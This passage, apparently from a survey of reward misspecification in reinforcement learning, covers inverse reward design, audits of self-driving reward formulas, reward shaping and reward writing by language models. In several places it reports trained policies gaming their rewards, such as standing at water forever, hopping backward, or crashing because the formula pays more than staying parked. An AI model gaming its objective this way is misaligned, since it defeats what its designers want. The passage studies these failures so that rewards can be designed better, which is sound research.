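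They also found that identifying blind spots more accurately can lead to a worse result. When the demonstrator in Catcher took acceptable but imperfect actions, the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48 to 93 per cent, because the mismatches were spread more evenly over the safe states. But the average reward fell from 45 to −10. The system underestimated how common blind spots were and asked for help at 15 per cent of steps instead of 29. Both results used 50,000 labels, which is a lot for a game with three inputs.

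### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the designer rather than the supervisor. In its example, an engineer expects a robot to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot then comes to lava, which she never considered. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives into it.

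They propose treating the formula as evidence about what she wants, gathered in one training world. A penalty for lava would have made no difference in a world without lava, so a formula with the penalty and one without it are equally plausible accounts of her wishes, whichever one she wrote.

To put this in symbols, let $\phi$ be a list of features of a route, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and let $w$ be a list of weights, so that the reward for the route is $w^\top\phi$. The designer has written the weights $\tilde w$ for the training world $\tilde M$. Her true weights $w^*$ are unknown. The probability that they equal some candidate $w$ is

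$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\,dv.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the features of the behaviour that her formula produces in the training world, and $\phi_v$ lists those of the behaviour that another formula $v$ would have produced there. The prior $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone sees her formula. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she picks a formula that leads to good behaviour. A candidate $w$ gains probability if the behaviour from her formula scores well under $w$ compared with the behaviour that other formulas would have produced.

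In a made-up example, a robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses and either 1 or 3 points for each grass cell, with equal prior probability. It can reach its target in the training world over 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. The engineer can choose a formula that sends it over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she chooses dirt. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of that choice is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4}) = 0.12$ if the grass penalty is 1, because the dirt route would be a pointless detour. If the penalty is 3, the probability is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-12}) = 0.998$. Her choice therefore raises the probability that the grass penalty is 3 from 50 to 89 per cent.

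Now suppose a lava cell is worth either +10 or −10, again with equal prior probability. Neither route has any lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. The update that changed the probabilities for grass therefore leaves the two lava values equally likely.

### Planning for the worst case

A robot can know that the lava weight is uncertain and still drive into lava. Suppose the new map offers a straight route across 3 cells of lava or a path of 8 cells of dirt. The engineer's formula, read literally, gives lava a weight of 0, so the lava route scores 0, the dirt route scores −8, and the robot drives into the lava. Averaging the candidate weights of +10 and −10 also gives 0, so the robot makes the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each option by the least favourable of a set of weights sampled from the posterior,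 the updated distribution over candidates. The lava route then scores −30, and the robot takes the dirt route.

An option's worst-case score depends on which reference point scores 0. If someone describes every option by its difference from option B, then B scores 0 under all weights. Any other option has a worst case below 0 unless it beats B under every candidate set of weights, so the cautious robot picks B whenever no such option exists. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in the training world worked best in their tests. It makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there.

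They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in testing the new cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. In both versions, the robot that followed the formula literally often entered the new cells, and the robot that used the inference reliably avoided them.

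A harder version removed the lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and the designer fitted her reward to samples of grass, dirt and target. When the inference used these raw numbers, it still kept the robot away from lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains. The classifier labeled some lava cells as "target", which removed most of the evidence that they were unusual before the reward entered the calculation.

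The method makes the robot cautious about everything new, including things that would be good for it to reach. If the lava in the example were gold with a true reward of +10 a cell, the calculation would be the same, and the robot would pass up 30 points and take a route that loses 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limit, but their experiments could not measure it, because they counted only the share of runs that touched lava, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

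*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) offers a better way to weigh the benefits of caution against its drawbacks, though for damaged robots rather than faulty rewards. A planner chooses among three routes or declines the mission. Two of the measures are how often it picks a route whose chance of success is below 70 per cent and how often it declines. A larger safety margin leads to fewer bad routes but more declined missions. Plotting both shows this trade-off, and a similar plot for lava and gold would show whether the worst-case rule is worth having.

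### Why designers misjudge a reward

Inverse reward design assumes that the engineer knows the training world and correctly judges, most of the time, how the robot will behave in it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) drop that assumption in *Expectation Alignment*. In their account, a designer starts with expectations, such as "reach this place" or "never enter that one", and picks a reward that would meet them in the world as she imagines it. They formalize each expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits a set of states, with a frequency of zero for states it should avoid.

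Let $\mathcal D^H$ be the world as the designer believes it to be, including what the robot can do, and let $\mathcal D^R$ be the world the robot is actually in. Her reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy she thinks it could produce meets her expectations in $\mathcal D^H$. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal under that reward in $\mathcal D^R$ fails to meet at least one of her expectations. So she can go wrong by misunderstanding the world, by mispredicting which policy the reward will produce, or by misjudging whether that policy does what she wants.

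This also explains why a designer omits things from a reward. For example, she leaves out a penalty for jumping on the table because she believes the robot can't jump. For someone who develops a reward in a simulator, $\mathcal D^H$ is largely the simulator, so whatever the simulator lacks is easy to overlook.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use the framework to argue that there may be no "true reward" to infer. In their example, a supervisor has confused two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which relies on finding one reward that fits both worlds.

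The example proves less than that. Its formalism assigns each reward to a state and the action taken there, and the end states allow no actions, so the formula can only reward pressing a particular switch. A formula that rewarded reaching the safe state would work however the switches were wired. The practical lesson may be to reward outcomes instead of the means to them. The objection still applies when a designer's formula rewards a particular method, as shaping terms often do.

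Their own method starts from the written reward and the designer's beliefs, which it assumes are known, and works out every state she might want visited or avoided. It then looks for a policy that respects all of these expectations and, if there isn't one, asks her about particular states. On 11-by-11 grids with misplaced obstacles, it needed about 12 questions and a little over two minutes, and it is guaranteed never to return a policy that violates an expectation. A version of inverse reward design broke six expectations on average on the same grids. But that version skipped the inference over rewards and planned with one fixed formula, so it had neither the uncertainty nor the worst-case planning that kept the robot out of the lava. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

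### Asking a person or avoiding the unknown

The choice between the two remedies depends on whether a new object or terrain gives unfamiliar sensor readings. Lava gives readings unlike those of grass or dirt, so the inferred reward is uncertain there and the robot keeps away. An ambulance that gives the same readings as a van does not widen the range of candidate rewards, so the car drives on. The blind-spot method can deal with the ambulance, because a supervisor who recognises one can flag the state it shares with the van. But the supervisor has to provide that label first, so the method gives no protection against a danger that nobody has met.

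A warehouse robot can stop and wait for an answer, but a car with an ambulance behind it has only seconds. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that people are slow even to give corrections, so a system may link a correction to the wrong action.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, tested the ambulance case on a simulated three-lane highway. The car trained among cars and trucks but no ambulances. The person's demonstrations came from roads without trucks, so the person had a blind spot too. The method learned from both sets of data when each should drive. It received nearly as much reward as a hand-over rule trained directly in the complete world, and clearly more than the car or the person alone.

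This car always had ambulance detectors but had learned to ignore them, which makes the task much easier than the original one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that if a car's sensors give a usable hint for only 30 per cent of ambulances, the car can learn to hand over control for those. It would presumably drive on for the other 70 per cent, so the method is limited by its assumption that blind spots correlate with sensed features.

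Treating every novelty as a warning caused a problem in the same experiment. The trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. When the researchers let the method use every feature, it associated red trees with danger and gave the person control all the time. They solved this by keeping only the features that helped predict how the person drove. The person drove the same way past trees of any colour, so the researchers dropped tree colour but kept ambulances. Demonstrations can therefore separate the novelties that matter from those that don't, which the worst-case rule for lava cannot do on its own.

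### Getting the missing case in front of the designer

Later work has mostly used the inference from inverse reward design to help people write better rewards before the robot is deployed. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked 60 people to set reward weights for a seven-jointed arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the target movement and adjusted four sliders to reproduce it. They either looked for one setting that worked in all the scenes or chose a separate setting for each. The software combined the separate settings by treating each as evidence valid only for its own scene.

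Across this study and one with 30 people on grid maps, separate settings took 51 per cent less time on average. In scenes that nobody had tuned for, they also led to 70 per cent less regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In further grid tests, the advantage was greatest when each scene contained some of the relevant features but not all of them, which is probably typical of real design work, where no single test drive includes rain, roadworks and a school. But the software planned with the average of the inferred rewards, so separate settings would not help with a hazard missing from every scene.

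*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for the missing situations. After each version of the reward, the program searches a large set of simulated traffic situations for the one that would most reduce its uncertainty about what the designer wants. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the reward's weights. In tests with 14 robotics experts from He and Dragan's university, this method led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than showing the experts random or crowded situations.

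Crowded scenes were poor tests, likely because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. The program once proposed a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused the car to crash. Other proposals exposed near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules for bad driving, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

The program can only propose situations its simulator can generate, which here meant new positions for cars and traffic cones. He and Dragan acknowledge that if the deployed robot meets something drastically different, it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their method would find a dangerous arrangement of ordinary cars, but it would never propose a situation with an ambulance. The car, a simple model, and Ratner and colleagues' robot arm were both simulated, so neither study tested how well the inference works with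 a physical robot's noisy sensors.

The same gap appears in another form when robots infer their reward from human teaching. If a person demonstrating a task ignores some feature of it, the demonstrations contain almost no information about how much that feature matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that finds such features, explains in plain language what the robot has inferred about them, and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses how to choose questions that settle how much the neglected features matter. Such targeted questions avoid both the blanket caution of the lava robot and the thousands of labels that the blind-spot method needs. However, both papers assume an initial list of candidate features, so someone still has to think of ambulances, or supply a source of features that includes them, before the robot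 can ask about them.

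## Driving rewards checked on paper and tuned by trial and error

People who write rewards for self-driving cars know to penalise crashes, but they must also decide how large the penalty should be relative to the points for a metre of progress or a second of delay. A simulator offers little guidance, since a crash there means only a restart. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had made this decision. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, usually in correspondence with the people who wrote them. They mostly calculated the total reward that a published formula would give for drives that anyone can judge, which requires neither a car nor a simulator.

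### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, which amount to these questions:

1. Does the formula reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result?
2. When people agree that one drive is better than another, does the better drive get the higher total?
3. How much risk of a crash does the formula accept in exchange for arriving, and would people accept the same risk?
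4. Does the trained policy have a bad habit that earns it points, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward again?
5. Is a result that people care about missing, such as the comfort of passengers?
6. Does the formula count one result twice, for example through a collision penalty and a separate charge for repairs?
7. Did the designers adjust the formula by watching how well policies trained on it?
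8. Does the publication leave out part of the problem, such as the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run?

Failing any of the first four means the formula has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 reward functions clearly contained shaping terms, the extra rewards that question 1 is about, and another two arguably did. These terms gave points for overtaking, steering straight or staying in lane. Such behaviours are usually signs of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Jaritz and colleagues noticed that their own racing car always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which kept it off the best line.

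Genuine goals can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages a car from accelerating, even to escape danger. But if the weights are right, a policy that gives up some of one goal for more of another is better overall. By contrast, a policy can collect more of a lane-keeping bonus while doing worse on everything the designers wanted.

### The crash rate a reward accepts

For questions 2 and 3, Knox and colleagues imagined three drives. In one the car drives well until it crashes halfway, in another it stays parked, and in the third it arrives. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain crash. Nine of the ten formulas allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Here are five of the nine, without discounting:

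| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Driving in a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

(For the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula and their final result both require about −2,342.)

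The town formula comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same amount the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Crashing still lowers the car's score, because it ends the run and forfeits the points for the rest of the route. But a car that sets off and crashes scores higher than one that never moves, so the formula rewards setting off even when a crash is certain.

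The intersection and crowd formulas have the three drives in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they accept. Let $p$ be the probability of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

$$G_{park} = p\,G_{arrive} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G_{park}-G_{crash}}{G_{arrive}-G_{crash}}.$$

Isele and colleagues (2018) wrote the intersection formula. It subtracts 0.01 points per time step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a crash and adds 1 for reaching the other side. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, a success is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway is worth $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$, and waiting until the 20-second limit is worth −1. Then

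$$p = \frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+10.1} = 0.835.$$

Under this formula, a policy that crashes on 16 per cent of its attempts scores higher than one that stays still. The scores are equal when the crash rate is 16.5 per cent, which gives $0.835/0.165 \approx 5.06$ successful crossings for every crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 0.11 km.

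Other assumptions give similar answers. The distance is about 0.14 km with the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used in training, and about 0.26 km if a parked car gets no time penalty. The crowd formula was the most cautious of the nine, at 1.02 km per crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted the police-reported crash rates of American drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least, and those aged 16 to 17, who crash most. They also estimated the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the sober rate by 37. None of the nine formulas required driving as safe as the drunk teenager's. Even under the crowd formula, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable, which implies that the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km.

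The comparison is somewhat unfair to the papers. Human averages include long stretches of empty road, whereas a 20-metre intersection is hazardous throughout, and many small human collisions are never reported to the police. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

### Would a realistic penalty work?

Suppose Isele and colleagues had set their formula to require 2,000 km per crash, or 100,000 crossings. By the same calculation, the crash penalty would be about 180,000 points instead of 10. An untrained policy that crashes in half its attempts would lose 90,000 points per attempt on average, compared with 1 point for waiting. It would soon learn to wait and never get the practice it needs to drive well.

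This is the main practical argument for lenient penalties. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. No single lenient value is right throughout training, because the penalty that encourages practice without encouraging recklessness depends on how good the policy currently is. They did not train a policy this way, and they leave showing that it works to future research.

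A broader defence is that these rewards were research tools, not meant for the road. The papers were about whether an algorithm could learn to drive in a simulator, and one of the seven formulas that failed the crash test was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. They also call the reviewed work excellent in many regards. The defence is a fair reply to the comparison with drunk teenagers, since a formula can be useful in the laboratory without specifying how a real car should drive.

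It does less to answer the other findings. Most of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms compared their policies by measures other than total reward, and only three reported the total. If a policy crashes often, a reader can't easily tell whether the algorithm learned badly or learned exactly what the formula rewarded. And a crash penalty that is adequate because simulated crashes do no damage suits only the simulator, and becomes dangerous when someone reuses the formula, or the policy, for a real car.

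### Tuning until the policy looks right

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they liked the result.

Trial and error removes the faults that the designer can see, but faults that don't show up in the simulator remain. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that tuning had removed them, since a car that drove in circles would have prompted another round. The tuned weights also depend on the algorithm and on the length of the trial runs, and designers typically train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning. Da and colleagues' claim that researchers design rewards around whatever simulator they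 have is thus well supported for driving.

Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune a shaping term this way if they keep it separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if they have learned something about what they want by watching a policy. To set the weights, the researchers suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Some terms would still be difficult. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway earns the same progress reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most people would prefer the second.

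Readers could rarely have checked the rewards in these papers, because only one of the ten, by Liang and colleagues, fully stated the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The time step matters because halving it would double the penalty per second of waiting in Isele and colleagues' formula.

### What tuning does to a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the consequences in a game small enough for them to know the right answer. A creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

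The researchers trained policies on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of rewards is in the same order in both, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, about 53 per cent of pairs kept the same order, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. When the researchers compared rankings of 107 rewards across four different algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

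One reward scored 232,055 out of a possible million with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. These were the extremes among many comparisons, so some of the difference was luck. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap.

The low correlations probably overstate the problem a little. Each score was an average of only ten runs, and where many rewards perform about equally well, their order depends on chance. The true score also counted all of training, so it favours rewards that lead to fast learning over those that lead to a good final policy. Still, the repeated runs confirm that a reward can work well with one algorithm and fail with another.

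Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for the game and choose an algorithm. All had experience with reinforcement learning, though most were students. Training on the true score would have worked, but 97 per cent of them added shaping. On average, each participant tried about four different rewards.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 14 did when the corners were opposite. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 point for being neither, and negative points for the other two states. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 points a step and never eating, even though each number seems reasonable for its state. Most participants (83 per cent) chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only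 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

This reward mismatch involves no error in the physics. The rules of movement are the same in every layout, but a reward that is right when food and water are close together becomes wrong when they are far apart. The game moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new policy, so someone who trained only a few may never have seen the layout that broke the reward. The program by He and Dragan addresses this weakness by picking revealing traffic scenes for a designer to look at.

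Booth and colleagues also looked at the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was right at least for adjacent corners. They report that 15 of these (68 per cent) overfitted their reward to an algorithm. They counted a participant if any reward the person had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. Even someone who picked the best reward for the algorithm they were using could easily meet that definition.

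### Shaping that is safe under any physics

Designers add shaping terms because a reward for success alone can be too rare to learn from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

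$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The best policies are then the same as before, whatever the transition dynamics. Any other kind of additive shaping changes the best policies under some dynamics.

The proof of the first half takes one line. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

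because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the run goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and their order stays the same. For runs that end, the potential should be zero in every end state, or the robot keeps some points that depend on where it stopped.

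The potential works like height on a hill. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) points out that a loop through a series of states earns no net bonus, so driving in circles doesn't increase the robot's total bonus. The progress reward of the Habitat navigation robots had nearly this form, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. For walking robots, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with direct shaping. Direct shaping rewards the robot at every step for how well it is currently doing, while potential-based shaping rewards only improvement.

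An invented example shows why "whatever the dynamics" matters when a robot leaves its simulator. A robot earns 10 points for reaching a charging dock and loses 1 for each step. It can take a ramp (one step to the top and one more to the dock) or a corridor of four steps. The formula also subtracts 4 points whenever the robot slides down the ramp, but it never slides in the simulator. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for each climb to the top. The robot can't turn around on the ramp, so in the simulator it collects this bonus at most once.

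On the real ramp, the robot slides back to the start in half of its attempts to leave the top. If it keeps trying, it needs two climbs and slides back once on average.

| Dynamics and reward | Ramp | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No slipping, task reward | 8 | 6 |
| No slipping, with the bonus | 11 | 6 |
| Slipping, task reward | 2 | 6 |
| Slipping, with the bonus | 8 | 6 |
| Slipping, with a potential of 3 at the top | 2 | 6 |

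In the simulator the ramp is best with or without the bonus, so testing there would not reveal a problem. With slipping, the corridor is best for the task, but the bonus keeps the robot on the ramp. In the last row the engineer uses a potential of 3 at the top and 0 everywhere else (with $\gamma = 1$). The robot still gains 3 points for climbing but loses them when it leaves the top in either direction, so the totals match the task reward.

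A policy trained only in the simulator and then kept fixed takes the ramp with or without the bonus, and it slides because the simulator doesn't model slipping. The bonus causes harm when the engineers try to correct this by adding slipping to the simulator or continuing training on the robot. The task reward alone would then teach the policy to take the corridor, but the bonus keeps it on the ramp. Domain randomization would fail for the same reason if the simulated ramps were as slippery as the real one.

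According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), reward design assumes that the training environment matches the real dynamics, or that designers can adjust it without significantly changing its meaning. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged without this assumption. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that, under certain conditions, it is still the only addition to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy, even when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible.

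The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Wiewiora proved that for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting with different estimates. A poor potential is therefore equivalent to poor starting estimates, which can make learning much slower. Designers may also find it hard to express their advice as a potential, which may partly explain why none of the eight closely studied driving papers with shaping terms discussed any such guarantee.

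### Automated tuning

Language models now run the same loop of writing a reward, training a policy and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on simulated robot tasks with equal amounts of training. Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because they mostly adjusted weights, much as human designers do. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including summarising the feedback for the language model and keeping the policy version that scored highest on its own reward.

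Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the policies and rated whether the robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score on simple arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on humanoid tasks (0.26). Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine reached at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. These earned a comparable reward, so the problem was the benchmark's formula rather than a quirk of training.

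A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The force was hard to see on video, so a person tuning the reward by eye might also have missed it. Only two people rated naturalness, and they disagreed fairly often about what counts as natural for a robot arm. They rarely disagreed about the humanoid, which got the lowest possible score in 70 of their 73 ratings.

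### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Question 2 of the audit can be answered with a number. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how far a reward agrees with a person's preferences, now known as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of recorded runs, and software checks which run in each pair has the higher total reward. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, minus the share on which they disagree. (With ties, it is Kendall's tau in its usual corrected form.) For the three imaginary drives, the CARLA formula agrees with the person on two pairs and disagrees on one, so its coefficient is $2/3 - 1/3 = 0.33$.

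Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people tune rewards. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match one expert's preferences. Everyone could see the total reward for each run, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was barely statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Policies trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad 100 per cent of the time.

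The participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also had software learn the weights directly from the rankings. A few badly misjudged pairs can strongly affect the result of the usual learning method, so theirs limits the influence of each pair. They showed in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that human judgement can set the size of a crash penalty. They used 118 ranked pairs of runs to describe timid or aggressive driving. The software learned a collision penalty of 2.4 from the timid rankings, nearly five times the standard 0.5, and a penalty near zero from the aggressive ones. The timid policies collided less often than policies trained on the standard reward but finished in worse positions.

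However, agreement on rankings is not enough to make that penalty safe. Isele and colleagues' formula puts the three imaginary drives in the right order and would score a perfect 1, even though it allows a crash every 0.11 km. Rankings of single runs show which outcome is worse but not by how much, and the risks a policy takes depend on the size of that difference. The coefficient as first introduced compares distributions of runs, so a designer could ask people to compare gambles, such as 1,000 safe arrivals and one crash against never leaving the garage. But *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the coefficient can mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

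## Walking robots with and without safety terms in the reward

Language models also write rewards for robots that leave the simulator. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a small four-legged robot on two such rewards. The policy trained on the first reward ran faster in the simulator, but on the real track the robot fell on its face at the starting line. The second reward came from a prompt that asked for steady, gentle movement, and the robot walked when trained on it. The comparison nearly isolates a reward's contribution to a failure on hardware, though the randomized physics also mattered a great deal.

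### How a language model writes a reward

The method extends Eureka, an earlier system from several of the same researchers. Eureka runs the usual loop of writing, training and revising on a batch of rewards at a time. A language model writes the rewards as short programs, using a task description and the simulator's source code. Eureka ranks the resulting policies by a task score that people define, then returns the best reward to the model with its score and a record of how each term changed during training. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

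Eureka assumes that the policy will be used in the simulator. A simulated robot can often go faster by overworking its motors or by moving in a way that works only on simulated ground, and neither lowers its score. If one candidate reward penalises effort and another doesn't, the second will tend to produce the faster policy, so Eureka's selection by score removes safety terms.

Engineers could add the missing penalties afterwards, but they would have to choose them and balance them against the rest of the reward, and too heavy a penalty makes the robot move too cautiously. Ma and colleagues instead put the safety requirements in the prompt. They asked GPT-4 for a reward that would make the robot run at exactly 2 m/s and be "as steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate". They also asked for a level torso about 34 cm off the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away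 from their limits.

The score used to select the best reward still measured only speed. For each step it was $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$, where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second. In the simulator, the policy trained on the plain reward (the one written without the safety instruction) ran at 1.83 m/s and the policy trained on the safety-instructed reward at 1.70 m/s. Held steady, these speeds would score 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so the plain reward would have won a direct comparison. The safety terms remained because the prompt required them, and among the candidates that included them, those whose safety terms slowed the robot less still scored higher.

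Safety terms don't always lower the score. In a later experiment, the robot's score was how long it stayed balanced on a yoga ball. The model's first reward gave smooth movement a weight of 0.1. In its revision, the model raised this to 0.5 and changed the height term, and the average score during training rose from 116 to 408. Jerky movement makes a robot fall off a ball even in a simulator, so gentle movement also helped the score.

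### The reward for walking

The final reward for walking is a product of five factors:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5\lVert g-g_0\rVert}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. The vector $g$ is the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, and $g_0$ is its value when the robot is level. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. Each factor lies between 0 and 1. People had already named all five considerations in the prompt, so the language model supplied only the form of the terms and the numbers.

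The plain reward is a sum:

$$r = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert,$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the body rotates. It has a term for smoothness, and a heavier one than the product has. At full speed, a change of size 1 in the action costs 0.25 points in the sum and about 0.10 in the product. What it lacks is any interest in the robot's posture.

Suppose one gait moves at 2 m/s with the torso 10 cm too low and tilted by 10 degrees, and another moves upright at 1 m/s. If both are equally smooth, the product is higher for the upright gait, at 0.37 against $0.61 \times 0.42 = 0.25$ for the crouching one. The sum in the plain reward is higher for the crouching gait, at 1 against 0.61 before the penalties.

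When a reward multiplies its terms, speed can't make up for bad posture, because the speed factor never exceeds 1 and the other factors scale it down. A single joint outside its limits reduces the reward for that step to zero. The product is also never negative, so a robot can't improve its total by falling early to escape further penalties, as it sometimes can when the terms are added. However, a policy that violates a joint limit at every step gets zero reward whatever else it does, which leaves little information for training to improve it.

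### What the safety terms contributed on the robot

The real robot was a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged machine with twelve joints, and the track was 5 metres long. The human design for comparison had twelve reward terms, including penalties for torque and collisions, and its own randomization ranges. For the full method, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose 16 sets of randomization ranges and tested all the resulting policies on the robot.

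| Reward | Randomized physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety-instructed | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Safety-instructed | human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Safety-instructed | GPT-4's ranges, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
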